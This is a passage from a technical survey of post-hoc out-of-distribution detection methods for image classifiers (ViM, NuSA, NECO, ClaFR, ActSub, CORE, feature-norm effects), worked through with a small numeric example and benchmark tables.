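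Used post hoc, NuSA needs only the last layer's weights and no training images. Its weakness is that the null space may contain only the zero vector. A ViT-B/16 has 768 features and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the 1,000 weight vectors can span all 768 dimensions. If they do, every direction affects some logit and every input has a NuSA of exactly 1. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so with 1,000 classes its null space always has at least 1,048 dimensions.

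### What training images rarely use

The residual depends on the training features instead of the classifier's weights. Choose an origin o, collect the vectors h − o of many training images as the rows of a matrix X, and compute the eigenvectors of XᵀX. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the training vectors along its eigenvector. The D eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace, and the residual is what remains of a vector after removing its projection onto that subspace. With the other N − D eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix R, where N is the number of features, its size is

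$$\|r(h)\| = \|R^\top(h-o)\|$$

Suppose in the two-class example the origin is zero and the first two axes span the principal subspace. The residual then consists of the third and fourth activations. Its size is √(0.8² + 0.1²) = 0.81 for the familiar input and √(4.4² + 1.5²) = 4.65 for the unfamiliar one.

These values differ from the null-space sizes of 0.26 and 3.71 because the two methods remove different parts of the feature vector. The vector (1, 1, 0, 0) lies in the principal subspace, so its residual is zero, but its null-space part has size 0.82. The vector (1, 1, 1, 0) is the sum of the two class weight vectors, so it has no null-space part, but its residual has size 1. The directions that are common in training images are therefore not always the ones that affect the logits. The residual also exists for any number of classes, as long as D is smaller than N. With 768 features and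 D = 512, it covers 256 directions.

Using the feature residual as a score predates ViM. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo proposed a feature reconstruction error in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) and used it again in *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-Of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection* (2022). They compress a feature vector to a few dimensions, reconstruct it, and use the distance between the original and the reconstruction as the score. Their work included linear subspaces, although Wang and colleagues say earlier methods were nonlinear. For linear subspaces, the reconstruction error and ViM's residual differ mainly in where they place the origin.

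Principal component analysis (PCA) normally puts the origin at the mean of the training features, so its leading directions are those along which the features vary most. ViM uses a different origin, so a direction can enter the principal subspace because its values are large, even if they hardly vary. If the third activation were close to 5 for every training image, ViM would probably treat it as principal, and a value of 0 in an unfamiliar image would add nothing to the residual. With mean-centred PCA, the difference of 5 would add to the residual.

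Both versions share another weakness. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) explain in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that the PCA error combines the angle between the feature vector and the subspace with the length of the vector, both measured from the mean. The length is typically greater for ID images, which raises their error and offsets the effect of the angle. Dividing the error by the length of the feature vector reduces the problem. *NECO* (2023) also uses a ratio, the share of the feature vector's length that lies inside the principal subspace. ViM's residual still depends on length. If we shrink the unfamiliar input to a tenth of its size, its residual falls from 4.65 to 0.46, below the familiar input's 0.81, so the residual alone would rank the pair wrongly.

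### ViM step by step

Steps 1 to 3 need to run only once per network.

1. Move the origin to o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. If some feature vector has a logit of zero for every class, o is the shortest such vector.
2. Run a sample of training images through the network, subtract o from their features and find the D principal directions.
3. Compute the constant α, the training images' average top logit divided by their average residual size:

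$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_i \max_k z_k(x_i)}{\sum_i \|r(h_i)\|}$$

4. For a new input, compute the ordinary logits and the residual. The virtual logit is the size of the residual times α:

$$z_0=\alpha\,\|r(h)\|$$

5. Append z_0 to the C ordinary logits and apply the softmax. The probability of the extra class is the ViM score:

$$\text{ViM}(x)=\frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0}+\sum_{k=1}^{C}e^{z_k}}$$

Unlike the energy score and MSP, ViM gives higher scores to unfamiliar inputs. It leaves the ordinary logits unchanged, so the predicted class and classification accuracy don't change.

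The shift in step 1 is meant to absorb the biases, so that the logits become W(h − o). The two-class example has no biases, so its origin stays at zero. If both classes had a bias of 0.5, the origin would move to (−0.33, −0.33, −0.33, 0), where both logits are zero. The shift works for every feature vector if the class weight vectors are linearly independent, which is possible only with at least as many features as classes. Wang and colleagues state the result without this condition. With 768 features and 1,000 classes, there is generally no point where all logits are zero, and o is the point that comes closest. This does little harm, because the shift affects only the residual, and step 5 uses the original logits, including the biases.

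Step 3 puts the residual on the same scale as the logits. If the familiar input represents the whole training set, α is 2.4/0.81, or about 3. This gives the following scores:

| | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the residual | 0.81 | 4.65 |
| Virtual logit | 2.42 | 13.95 |
| Energy score | 2.55 | 3.14 |
| Virtual logit minus energy score | −0.13 | 10.80 |
| ViM probability | 0.47 | 0.99998 |

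The fourth row follows from the definition of ViM. Since the sum of the exponentiated ordinary logits equals e raised to the energy score S_E, the ViM probability is

$$\text{ViM}(x)=\frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0}+e^{S_E(x)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_0-S_E(x))}}$$

and its log-odds are

$$\log\frac{\text{ViM}(x)}{1-\text{ViM}(x)}=z_0-S_E(x)=\alpha\,\|r(h)\|-\log\sum_{k=1}^{C}e^{z_k}$$

The log-odds rise whenever the probability rises, so both forms rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC and FPR95. With the sign reversed, ViM is the energy score minus a penalty for the residual. The subtraction is also safer numerically, because in 32-bit arithmetic a probability whose log-odds exceed about 17 rounds to exactly 1, which would make very unfamiliar inputs indistinguishable.

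This form also shows why the threshold has to come from the scores of ID images, as with other methods, rather than being set at a probability of 0.5. On the training sample, step 3 makes the average virtual logit equal to the average top logit. The energy score exceeds the top logit by at most log C, so the average log-odds for training images lie between −log C and 0. A typical familiar image can therefore have a ViM probability only slightly below 0.5, like the familiar input in the example.

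Subtracting the energy score also helps identify the shrunken unfamiliar input. Its virtual logit is 1.39 and its energy score is 0.94, so its log-odds are about 0.5, still above the familiar input's −0.13. Shrinking a vector reduces its residual, but it also reduces the logits, which lowers the energy score that ViM subtracts.

### Results on BiT

Wang and colleagues tested ViM mainly on BiT (Big Transfer), a ResNet variant with group normalization, trained on ImageNet. They grouped the methods by the information each uses. KL Matching compares an input's softmax probabilities with the average probabilities for each class. The Mahalanobis score is the distance from the feature vector to the nearest class average, adjusted for the spread of the training features in each direction. The values in the table are AUROC.

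| Method | Information used | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | probabilities | 84.16% | 79.80% | 87.92% | 57.12% | 77.25% |
| KL Matching | probabilities | 88.96% | 86.92% | 92.95% | 65.68% | 83.63% |
| Energy | logits | 84.77% | 81.09% | 84.47% | 63.59% | 78.48% |
| Residual | features | 80.58% | 97.66% | 76.76% | 81.57% | 84.14% |
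| Mahalanobis | features and training labels | 83.10% | 97.33% | 85.70% | 80.37% | 86.62% |
| ReAct | features and logits | 88.94% | 90.64% | 91.45% | 67.07% | 84.53% |
| ViM | features and logits | 91.54% | 98.92% | 89.30% | 83.87% | 90.91% |

The residual and the energy score fail on different images. The residual is more than 16 points better than energy on Textures but almost 8 points worse on iNaturalist. ViM, which combines the two, beats both on all four sets. Its average FPR95 was 41.46%, compared with 79.68% for energy, 56.23% for the residual and 53.34% for Mahalanobis, the next best method. NuSA, which like the residual uses no class information, reached an AUROC of 95.50% on Textures, slightly lower than the residual's.

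ReAct falls in between on Textures. It clips individual activations, so a very large activation can affect the clipped logits even if it would not stand out in the ordinary logits. But clipping cannot recover an activation that has no weight in any class. Wang and colleagues capped activations at the 99th percentile because the usual 90th did much worse on this network.

These figures date from 2022, before ASH and SCALE. Two of the test sets also favour methods that use the features directly. ImageNet-O contains only images that fooled a ResNet-50, which probably puts scores based on a related network's logits at a disadvantage. Without ImageNet-O, ViM averages 93.25%, and its lead over the second-best method falls from 4.3 to 2.9 points.

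ViM accepted too few of the Textures images. Wang and colleagues removed four categories that overlap with ImageNet classes, but Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected a sample of the remaining images and found ImageNet objects in about 20% of them. ViM accepted only 4.69% of the set at the usual threshold, so if the sample is representative, it rejected at least three quarters of the images that showed an ImageNet object. Its score on this set seems to respond strongly to the close-up, patterned look of the photographs, and not only to the absence of a known class.

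A later test of a BiT-S network was less favourable to ViM. On the hand-checked images of NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 77.9% for ViM, 75.6% for energy and 80.1% for MSP. Adding the residual still improved on energy, but not by enough to beat MSP, the oldest baseline. ViM did better than MSP on FPR95, at 73.5% against 78.8%. The network was a different version from the one in the earlier test and less accurate on ImageNet (78.0% against 81.3%), so the test images may not account for the whole difference in results.

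### Why ViM gains less on iNaturalist

On iNaturalist, ViM came third, behind KL Matching and ReAct. Wang and colleagues suggest that its plant photographs leave too little in the residual. They measured the average residual on each OOD set:

| OOD set | Average residual | AUROC, residual alone | Gain of ViM over energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 4.65 | 76.76% | 4.83 points |
| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 80.58% | 6.77 points |
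| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 81.57% | 20.28 points |
| Textures | 8.16 | 97.66% | 17.83 points |

(iNaturalist's 4.65 matches the residual in the two-class example by coincidence.) The smaller the average residual, the worse the residual works as a detector. Many ImageNet photographs show leaves, petals and stems, which plants also have. If an unfamiliar flower has features similar to those of a daisy, which is an ImageNet class, most of its feature vector lies in directions that the training images' features also occupy. In the two-class example, an unfamiliar input with features (2.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1) would have a residual of 0.32 and a high logit for class A, so ViM would rate it as more familiar than the familiar input.

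Small residuals are probably only part of the explanation. ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O have almost the same average residual, yet ViM improves on energy by 20 points on the first and 7 on the second, so the gain also depends on how poorly the energy score performs. On iNaturalist, the energy score is unusually weak relative to other scores from the same logits, more than 3 points below MSP and more than 8 below KL Matching. Since ViM is energy minus a penalty, it starts from that weaker score.

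The residual also contains no information about classes. It is the same whether the rest of the feature vector matches one class closely or lies between several. Wang and colleagues argue that iNaturalist requires such fine distinctions, and the results for MOS, Huang and Li's detector, fit this view. MOS sorts the classes into groups and fine-tunes the network with an "other" option in each group. It reached 98.15% on iNaturalist, far above ViM, but only 82.35% on Textures and 60.62% on ImageNet-O. Applying the same groups to ViM without fine-tuning raised its AUROC on iNaturalist by less than a point, to 90.16%.

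### Choosing the subspace dimension and α

Wang and colleagues set D to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for the others. They chose 1,000, the number of ImageNet classes, based on the idea that the features of each class lie roughly along one direction. For networks with fewer features than classes, they recommend setting D to between a third and two thirds of the number of features. In their tests on BiT and a ViT, AUROC changed little over a wide range of D. With D at 1,000, the principal subspace takes up about half of BiT's 2,048 dimensions.

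One reason for this stability may be that α compensates for changes in the overall size of the residual. The definition of α allows us to write the virtual logit as

$$z_0=\bar m\,\frac{\|r(h)\|}{\bar r}$$

where m̄ and r̄ are the average top logit and the average residual size in the training sample. If a larger D shrinks every residual by a third, the virtual logits stay as they were. What counts is how an input's residual compares with the training average. With an average top logit of 20, a residual 25% above average gives a virtual logit of 25.

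When D is close to the number of features, familiar inputs can have very small residuals, so the same formula gives a large α and a small change in one activation can greatly change the virtual logit. In the two-class example, if the first three axes form the principal subspace, the familiar input's residual is only its fourth activation, 0.1, and α rises to 24. An otherwise identical input with a fourth activation of 0.2 would then have a virtual logit of 4.8 and log-odds of 2.2. If D equals the number of features, all residuals are zero and α is undefined.

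The constant α sets the balance between the energy score and the residual. At α = 0, ViM ranks inputs by the energy score alone, and as α grows, the ranking approaches that of the residual. In the two-class example, any value above about 0.15 ranks the pair correctly. Wang and colleagues multiplied α by various factors and found that a factor of about 1 worked best on both networks over all four OOD sets taken together. Other factors helped with some kinds of images and hurt with others. They recommend the default because it gives the energy score and the residual equal importance and the OOD images are not known in advance.

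The two terms are equal only on average. A detector depends on how much its scores vary between inputs, which α doesn't take into account. If residuals differ from their average by 2% and top logits by 30%, the energy score largely determines the ranking even though both terms have the same mean. The experiments suggest that the default works well on BiT and the ViT, but the formula doesn't guarantee a good balance on another network.

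### What ViM requires, and its limits

ViM needs no OOD images or class labels, but it needs more training features than most shaping methods do. Wang and colleagues used 200,000 ImageNet training images. ReAct uses its ID sample to set a single number, the cap, whereas ViM has to estimate 1,000 directions in a 2,048-dimensional space, which requires at least 1,000 images. Someone who has downloaded a network without its training data would first have to collect a large set of similar images.

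Once the subspace is known, ViM takes little compute. For BiT, R contains about 2.1 million numbers, roughly as many as the classifier's last layer has. With the features already extracted, ViM scored the 17,632 images of OpenImage-O in 1.5 seconds on a CPU, while KL Matching took 250 seconds and Mahalanobis more than 2,100.

Wang and colleagues note that ViM gains less on OOD sets with small residuals and that, because it doesn't retrain the network, it depends on the quality of the network's existing features. If the network gives two kinds of object the same features, no function of those features can separate them.

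Tests with artificial images revealed a weakness in ViM that photographs had not. Bitterwolf and colleagues generated simple inputs, such as the plain black, white or grey images that a covered or broken camera produces, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted more than 10% of them. ViM failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet, it accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none. The Mahalanobis score failed in the same way on this network, so the problem probably lies in the features. A blank image has no content that could produce unusual features, so its residual may be small.

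## Separating what the classifier uses from what it discards

NuSA and ViM each divide the feature vector in two, but some directions fit neither division well. A direction can have almost no effect on the logits, or it can affect the logits of some classes but not that of the predicted class. Four later methods place the boundary elsewhere and leave the network unchanged. By contrast, RecOE, from *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), is not post-hoc because it fine-tunes the network while learning one subspace for ID images and another for auxiliary outliers.

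### How much of the vector lies inside a subspace

NECO relies on neural collapse, a pattern that emerges when training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly. The feature vectors of each class contract towards their class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles, and the classifier's weight vectors line up with them. The means of C classes then span C − 1 dimensions, so three means form an equilateral triangle in a plane.

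*NECO* adds a claim about OOD images, that their average feature vector becomes nearly perpendicular to every ID class mean as training goes on. Measurements on a ResNet-18 and a ViT during training on CIFAR-10 support this for CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Familiar vectors should then lie mostly inside the principal subspace of the training features, and unfamiliar ones mostly outside it. The score is the share of the vector's length that lies inside:

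$$\text{NECO}(h)=\frac{\|P^\top h\|}{\|h\|}$$

The columns of P are the leading principal directions. In the two-class example, the first two axes span the principal subspace. The familiar input scores 2.01/2.17 = 0.93, and the unfamiliar one scores 0.36/4.66 = 0.08.

*NECO* proves that the average OOD vector scores zero under complete collapse, but acknowledges that individual OOD images can still score high. For example, the vectors (2, 0, 3, 0) and (−2, 0, 3, 0) each score 0.55, while their average, (0, 0, 3, 0), scores 0.

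For vision transformers, NECO multiplies the ratio by the largest logit, a step that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe as optional. Compared with using the largest logit alone, including the ratio raised the average AUROC on ImageNet from 92.99% to 94.05% for a ViT-B/16 and from 76.75% to 80.56% for a SwinV2. It lowered FPR95 by 5.62 and 7.99 points, respectively.

Computing a similar ratio doesn't require training images. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies singular value decomposition to the classifier's weights. The decomposition finds perpendicular directions in feature space and ranks them by their singular values, which measure how much a step of length 1 in each direction changes the logits. In the two-class example, a step along (1, 1, 1, 0) changes the logit vector by 1.22, a step along (1, −1,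 0, 0) changes it by 1.00, and a step perpendicular to both has no effect.

ClaFR (classifier-based feature reconstruction) keeps the strongest directions until they account for about 90% of the sum of all singular values. The score is the length of the feature vector's projection onto these directions, with no logit term. If the feature vector is first scaled to length 1, this score is NuSA without the weakest directions. The published pseudocode normalizes the vector, but its last line uses the unnormalized one. In the two-class example, where ClaFR keeps both directions, the normalized scores equal those of NuSA and rank the pair correctly. The unnormalized scores are 2.15 for the familiar input and 2.83 for the unfamiliar one, which is the wrong order.

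On a ResNet-50, ClaFR had a higher AUROC than the energy score on all five ImageNet test sets. The gain was 8.0 points on ImageNet-O, 6.8 on Textures and about 1 on SUN and iNaturalist. This network was trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and may favour angle-based scores. The only ablation varies the share of singular values kept, and results were similar between 80% and 95%. The experiments don't include NuSA, so they don't show whether leaving out the weakest directions improves on it.

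### Strong and weak directions

ActSub scores both sides of the boundary. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the same decomposition of the weights as ClaFR and proceed as follows:

1. Order the directions by singular value and split them after the k-th. The part of a feature vector along the first k directions is its decisive part, and the rest is its insignificant part. Choose k so that the two parts have about the same average length for training images.
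2. For a new input, apply SCALE to the decisive part, compute the logits and take their energy score, S_dec.
3. Compare the insignificant part with the insignificant parts of a random 10% of the training images. Average the cosine similarities to the closest ones to get c̄.
4. Combine the two:

$$S_{\text{ActSub}}=S_{\text{dec}}\cdot\big[-\log(1-\bar c)\big]^{\lambda}$$

For the ResNet-50, λ is 2. At that setting, a drop in c̄ from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the second factor from 5.3 to 2.6. Zöngür and colleagues choose λ using a validation set, which was NINCO for the four-set test below.

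The insignificant part includes the classifier null space and the directions that change the logits only slightly. One of these directions raises all logits equally, so it cannot change the class probabilities. In the ResNet-50, it nearly coincides with the direction of the smallest nonzero singular value. This is because the cross-entropy updates to the class weight vectors sum to zero over the classes, so training cannot build up a component that all classes share. The two-class example, where this direction is (1, 1, 1, 0) and has the largest singular value, therefore overstates how far one activation can raise every logit in a real network.

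Zöngür and colleagues give a separate reason for each score. SCALE selects the largest activations, and the insignificant part can change which ones are largest while hardly changing the logits. Removing that part should make the multiplier more consistent. They also argue that training barely affects the insignificant directions, so these behave like the features of a random network and can separate images that the classifier has not learned to separate. This analogy is loose because the trained layers below the classifier also produce these components.

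The argument about consistency also omits that projecting a non-negative vector can make some of its entries negative. In the two-class example, removing the null-space part of (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (0.83, −0.17, 0.33, 0). SCALE's ratio doesn't reliably measure the spread of a vector with negative entries, so its success on the decisive part needs further explanation.

On the ResNet-50, ActSub raised SCALE's average AUROC by 1.03 points and lowered its FPR95 by 4.91 points. The first four columns give AUROC.

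| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 98.17% | 95.02% | 92.26% | 97.37% | 95.71% | 20.05% |
| Decisive part only | 98.67% | 96.48% | 95.05% | 89.09% | 94.80% | 21.82% |
| Insignificant part only | 91.77% | 87.43% | 82.08% | 98.33% | 89.90% | 44.32% |
| ActSub | 98.51% | 96.40% | 94.40% | 97.66% | 96.74% | 15.14% |

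The decisive part alone beats SCALE on plants and scenes but falls 8 points behind it on Textures. The insignificant part alone does best on Textures and is much weaker elsewhere. The decisive part of a texture image can apparently resemble that of a training image even when the rest of its feature vector is unlike that of any training image.

The ablations on the OpenOOD sets for ImageNet show more precisely where this information lies:

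| Score | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE on the whole vector | 81.36% | 96.53% |
| SCALE after removing the null space | 81.68% | 96.35% |
| SCALE on the decisive part | 84.90% | 93.58% |
| Similarity of the insignificant part | 67.51% | 92.74% |
| SCALE on the decisive part, with similarity of the whole vector | 84.11% | 96.00% |
| SCALE on the decisive part, with similarity of the insignificant part (ActSub) | 84.24% | 96.96% |

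Removing only the null space hardly affects SCALE. Removing the weak directions as well improves SCALE by 3.2 points on near-OOD sets but worsens it by 2.8 points on far-OOD sets. So the directions that hurt SCALE on near-OOD images and help it on far-OOD images are mostly ones that the classifier uses, though weakly. Some of the near-OOD gain may come from tuning, because Zöngür and colleagues included stylized images from ImageNet-R among the ID images when they chose the percentile for the decisive part.

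The similarity term depends less on the split. Computing it from the whole vector lowers performance by 0.13 points on near-OOD sets and 0.96 on far-OOD sets. The choice of boundary can still matter a lot when similarity is the only score. Similarity computed in the residual of a 512-dimensional PCA subspace reached a far-OOD AUROC of only 71.55%. When Zöngür and colleagues forced the direction that raises all logits equally into the residual, AUROC rose to 90.62%.

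On a MobileNetV2, the second score closed only part of the gap to SCALE on Textures. The decisive part alone reached 92.58%, ActSub 94.95%, and SCALE 96.66%. On average, however, ActSub did better than SCALE, with 95.37% against 92.52%.

ActSub needs training images for the comparison, but not many. For the ResNet-50, replacing the 10% sample with cluster centres numbering 0.1% of the training images changed AUROC by about half a point on near-OOD sets and a tenth of a point on far-OOD sets.

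### A typical direction for each class

ViM treats the residual as a size. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, claim that its direction matters too, and that each class has its own. They use a different split, which depends on the predicted class ŷ. One part of the feature vector lies along that class's weight vector, and the remainder is everything perpendicular to it:

$$h_\perp = h-\frac{w_{\hat y}\cdot h}{\|w_{\hat y}\|^2}\,w_{\hat y}$$

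CORE averages the remainders of each class's training images and scales the average to length 1, which gives a typical direction μ for the class. The membership score of a new input is the cosine of the angle between its remainder and the μ of its predicted class. In the two-class example, the remainder is (0.08, 0.2, −0.16, 0.1) for the familiar input and (−1.7, 0.2, 3.4, 1.5) for the unfamiliar one. If the familiar input's remainder is typical of class A's training images, the membership score is 1 for the familiar input and −0.42 for the unfamiliar one.

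To combine this score with the energy score, CORE converts both to standard deviations from their averages on ID training images, and adds them:

$$S_{\text{CORE}}=\frac{S_E-\text{mean}(S_E)}{\text{sd}(S_E)}+\frac{\cos(h_\perp,\mu_{\hat y})-\text{mean}(\cos)}{\text{sd}(\cos)}$$

Unlike ViM's α, this rule matches the spreads of the two scores as well as their averages. Without normalization, CORE's average AUROC over five networks fell from 84.9% to 82.1%. The exact weights matter less, since giving one score from 30% to 70% of the total weight kept the average at 84.1% or above.

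The sum can miss an input with an abnormal score, because an energy score 3 standard deviations above average cancels a membership score 3 below. Yang, Kim and Bahk nevertheless describe it as an "or" rule that flags an input if either score is abnormal. A soft minimum is closer to an "or" rule, but it did slightly worse in their tests, at 83.8%.

Subtracting the average membership score of OOD images from that of ID images tests the claim about direction. The difference was between 0.048 and 0.086 for three convolutional networks, 0.267 for a ViT-B/16 and 0.325 for a Swin-B, and all five differences were statistically significant. On average, the remainders of ID images therefore point more towards the typical direction of their predicted class than those of OOD images do.

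This doesn't show that the direction is specific to the class. CORE doesn't subtract the overall mean from the features, and in a ResNet all features are non-negative, so remainders from different classes may largely share one direction. If ID images match that shared direction better than OOD images do, the test would still give a positive difference. A control that used one direction for all classes, or the direction of a wrong class, would show whether the class matters, but the paper doesn't include one.

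The ablation shows that the membership score is useful in either case. The values are average AUROCs over eight OOD sets per network.

| Score | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 80.3% | 77.2% | 82.0% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Membership | 75.3% | 76.3% | 84.3% | 82.3% | 88.2% |
| CORE | 82.1% | 80.8% | 86.7% | 84.3% | 90.7% |

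The summed score beats each of its two component scores on every network, but low correlation between them isn't a good explanation of the gains. Their correlation on ID images ranges from 0.06 for the Swin-B to 0.49 for the WideResNet, and the WideResNet gained the most from the combination, 3.6 points over its better single score. Yang, Kim and Bahk attribute the gains to the right angle between the two parts of the vector, which they say makes the scores fail on different images. But the energy score depends on both parts, because it uses all logits and the remainder affects every logit except that of the predicted class. In the two-class example, the remainder supplies 1.9 of the 2.4 in the unfamiliar input's logit for class B. Even two scores computed strictly from perpendicular parts could be correlated, because perpendicular directions don't imply statistical independence.

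### When there are more classes than features

If the 1,000 weight vectors of an ImageNet ViT-B/16 span its 768-dimensional feature space, NuSA gives every input the same score. But *NECO* measured an average AUROC of 90.92% for NuSA on this architecture, so either the weights don't span all 768 dimensions or the implementation left out weak directions.

NECO's ratio remains usable because its principal subspace can be smaller than the feature space. But its geometric justification no longer holds, because 1,000 class means at equal angles would need 999 dimensions. If the class means span the whole feature space, the OOD average cannot be perpendicular to all of them unless it is zero. *NECO* gives this as another reason to multiply the ratio by the largest logit.

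ClaFR would also discard weak directions even if none had a singular value of zero, because it cuts at 90%. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested only networks with more features than classes, so how well this works on other networks is unknown.

ActSub splits the directions the same way whether or not a null space exists. On a ViT-B/16, Zöngür and colleagues combined it with GEN, a score based on the softmax probabilities, because SCALE performs poorly on that model. AUROC rose from 76.30% to 78.45% on near-OOD sets but only from 91.35% to 91.62% on far-OOD sets, where ViM reached 92.84%.

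CORE removes a single direction, so its remainder has 767 dimensions in this network regardless of the number of classes. Calling this remainder discarded is misleading, because if the weights span the feature space, one can calculate the whole feature vector from the logits and the weights. The 5 points that CORE gains over energy on the ViT-B/16 would then come from information that the logits contain but the energy score loses when it reduces them to one number.

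### Which images the extra information helps to detect

The table gives the change in AUROC, in points, from energy alone to CORE on each test set, which shows where the membership score helps.

| OOD set | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | −2.7 | −1.4 | +4.0 |
| NINCO | +3.0 | +5.7 | +6.5 |
| ImageNet-O | +17.9 | +8.2 | +9.8 |
| Places | +0.2 | +4.7 | +8.0 |
| SUN | +1.5 | +3.1 | +6.6 |
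| iNaturalist | +3.9 | +5.0 | +3.4 |
| Textures | +10.5 | +6.9 | +9.6 |
| OpenImage-O | +2.8 | +7.7 | +5.7 |

On the ResNet-50, the gains are largest on Textures and ImageNet-O, as they were with ClaFR. ImageNet-O consists of images that a ResNet-50 gets wrong, so the gain there is weak evidence about ordinary images, but it has a large effect on the average. CORE and SCALE tie at 86.7% over the eight sets for the ResNet-50, but without ImageNet-O, SCALE leads 87.3% to 85.8%.

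For classes very similar to the training classes, the extra information can make detection worse. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, CORE was 6.0 points better than energy for SVHN but 1.8 points worse for CIFAR-10. NECO shows the same pattern more strongly on this architecture, with an AUROC 11.3 points higher than the largest logit's for SVHN and 5.2 points lower for CIFAR-10. An unfamiliar animal probably shares fur, legs and background with the training animals, so most of its feature vector resembles theirs, including the parts the classifier ignores.

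In the ResNet results, the parts of the vector that the classifier uses weakly or not at all mainly help detect images that look different from the training images, such as surface patterns and house numbers. For near-OOD images, the largest improvement came from ActSub's decisive part, as a result of removing the weak directions before shaping. The transformers are a partial exception, since CORE improved detection on NINCO with both and on SSB-Hard with the Swin-B.

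## Feature size and earlier layers as sources of information

NECO's ratio and CORE's membership score depend only on the direction of the feature vector. The energy score also depends on its length, often called the feature norm, because each logit equals

$$z_k = \|h\|\,\|w_k\|\cos\theta_k + b_k$$

where θ_k is the angle between the feature vector and the weight vector of class k. With small biases, doubling the length nearly doubles every logit. In the two-class example, the unfamiliar input has a length of 4.66 and the familiar one 2.17, which is enough to explain the wrong ranking. If we scale both vectors to length 1, the energy scores become 1.47 for the familiar input and 1.22 for the unfamiliar one.

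Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, propose a new training loss based on the relation between the length of the feature vector and that of the logit vector z. They give the bound

$$\sigma_{\min}\|h\|-\|b\|\;\le\;\|z\|\;\le\;\sigma_{\max}\|h\|+\|b\|$$

where σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest singular values of the classifier's weights. In the ResNets they measured, the length of the bias vector was only 2% to 4% of σ_max. The upper bound always holds, but the lower one can fail if the classifier has a null space, where a vector can grow without changing any logit. For the unfamiliar input, σ_min is 1 and there are no biases, so the logit vector should have a length of at least 4.66, but its length is 3.47. A ResNet-18 with 512 features and ten classes has a null space of at least 502 dimensions. The proportionality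 that Ding and colleagues observed in trained networks is therefore an empirical finding and doesn't follow from the bound.

### Why familiar images often have longer vectors

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the loss, but multiplying the logits does. If the network already classifies an image correctly, a longer feature vector widens the gaps between logits and lowers the loss. For example, doubling the familiar input's features reduces its loss from 0.15 to 0.03. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) gives this effect as a reason why unseen images often have shorter vectors. Training lengthens the vectors of training images, and it lengthens an unfamiliar image's vector only to the extent that the image activates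 the same units.

Ding and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with only two activations before the classifier, to plot each feature vector as a point. The points for OOD images, house numbers from SVHN, gathered near the origin. *DAVIS* (2026) describes the pattern as a general property of well-trained networks, whose activation statistics are consistently larger for ID images. It also finds that the ID and OOD averages differ more for the maximum activation than for the mean. This alone doesn't make the maximum a better detector, because the maximum may also vary more from image to image.

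Researchers still disagree about how general the pattern is. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, argue that it doesn't hold for all networks and that the evidence for it comes mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. Even *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, which relies on feature size, notes that unrecognizable or adversarial images can activate a network's filters.

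### Missing features and new features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that detectors based on a classifier's outputs succeed because unfamiliar images lack the features the network has learned, not because the network represents what is new in them. This would explain why their feature vectors are short. A house number has no fur, wings or wheels, so it strongly activates few of the units a CIFAR-10 network uses for animals and vehicles.

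If the hypothesis is right, these detectors should miss a new object that appears next to a familiar one. We can simulate this by raising the familiar input's fourth activation from 0.1 to 3.0. Its energy score stays at 2.55 and its length increases from 2.17 to 3.70, so neither measure makes it look less familiar. Its residual rises from 0.81 to 3.10, which a virtual logit would detect. But a virtual logit can help only if the new object activates some unit.

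The ranked activation profiles only partly fit the hypothesis. If OOD images lack learned features, their top activations should be weaker than those of in-distribution images. They are weaker in the network trained on CIFAR-10 but stronger in the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Guglielmo and Masana attribute this difference more to the network than to the images, because OOD images also have weaker top activations in the ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

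The ResNet-50 still gave OOD images lower energy scores on average. Strong activations raise the energy score most when they support the same class. OOD images may therefore lack a combination of features that support the same class in this network, even when some individual features are very strong.

### When length misleads a distance score

The energy score treats a long vector as familiar, but the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average μ_c can do the opposite. Its formula is

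$$d(h)=\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

Here Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes, so the score assumes that the features of every class follow a Gaussian with the same spread. In a high-dimensional space, nearly all the feature vectors of such a class would have about the same length. Müller and Hein found that feature lengths in a SwinV2-B transformer varied far more, both within and between classes.

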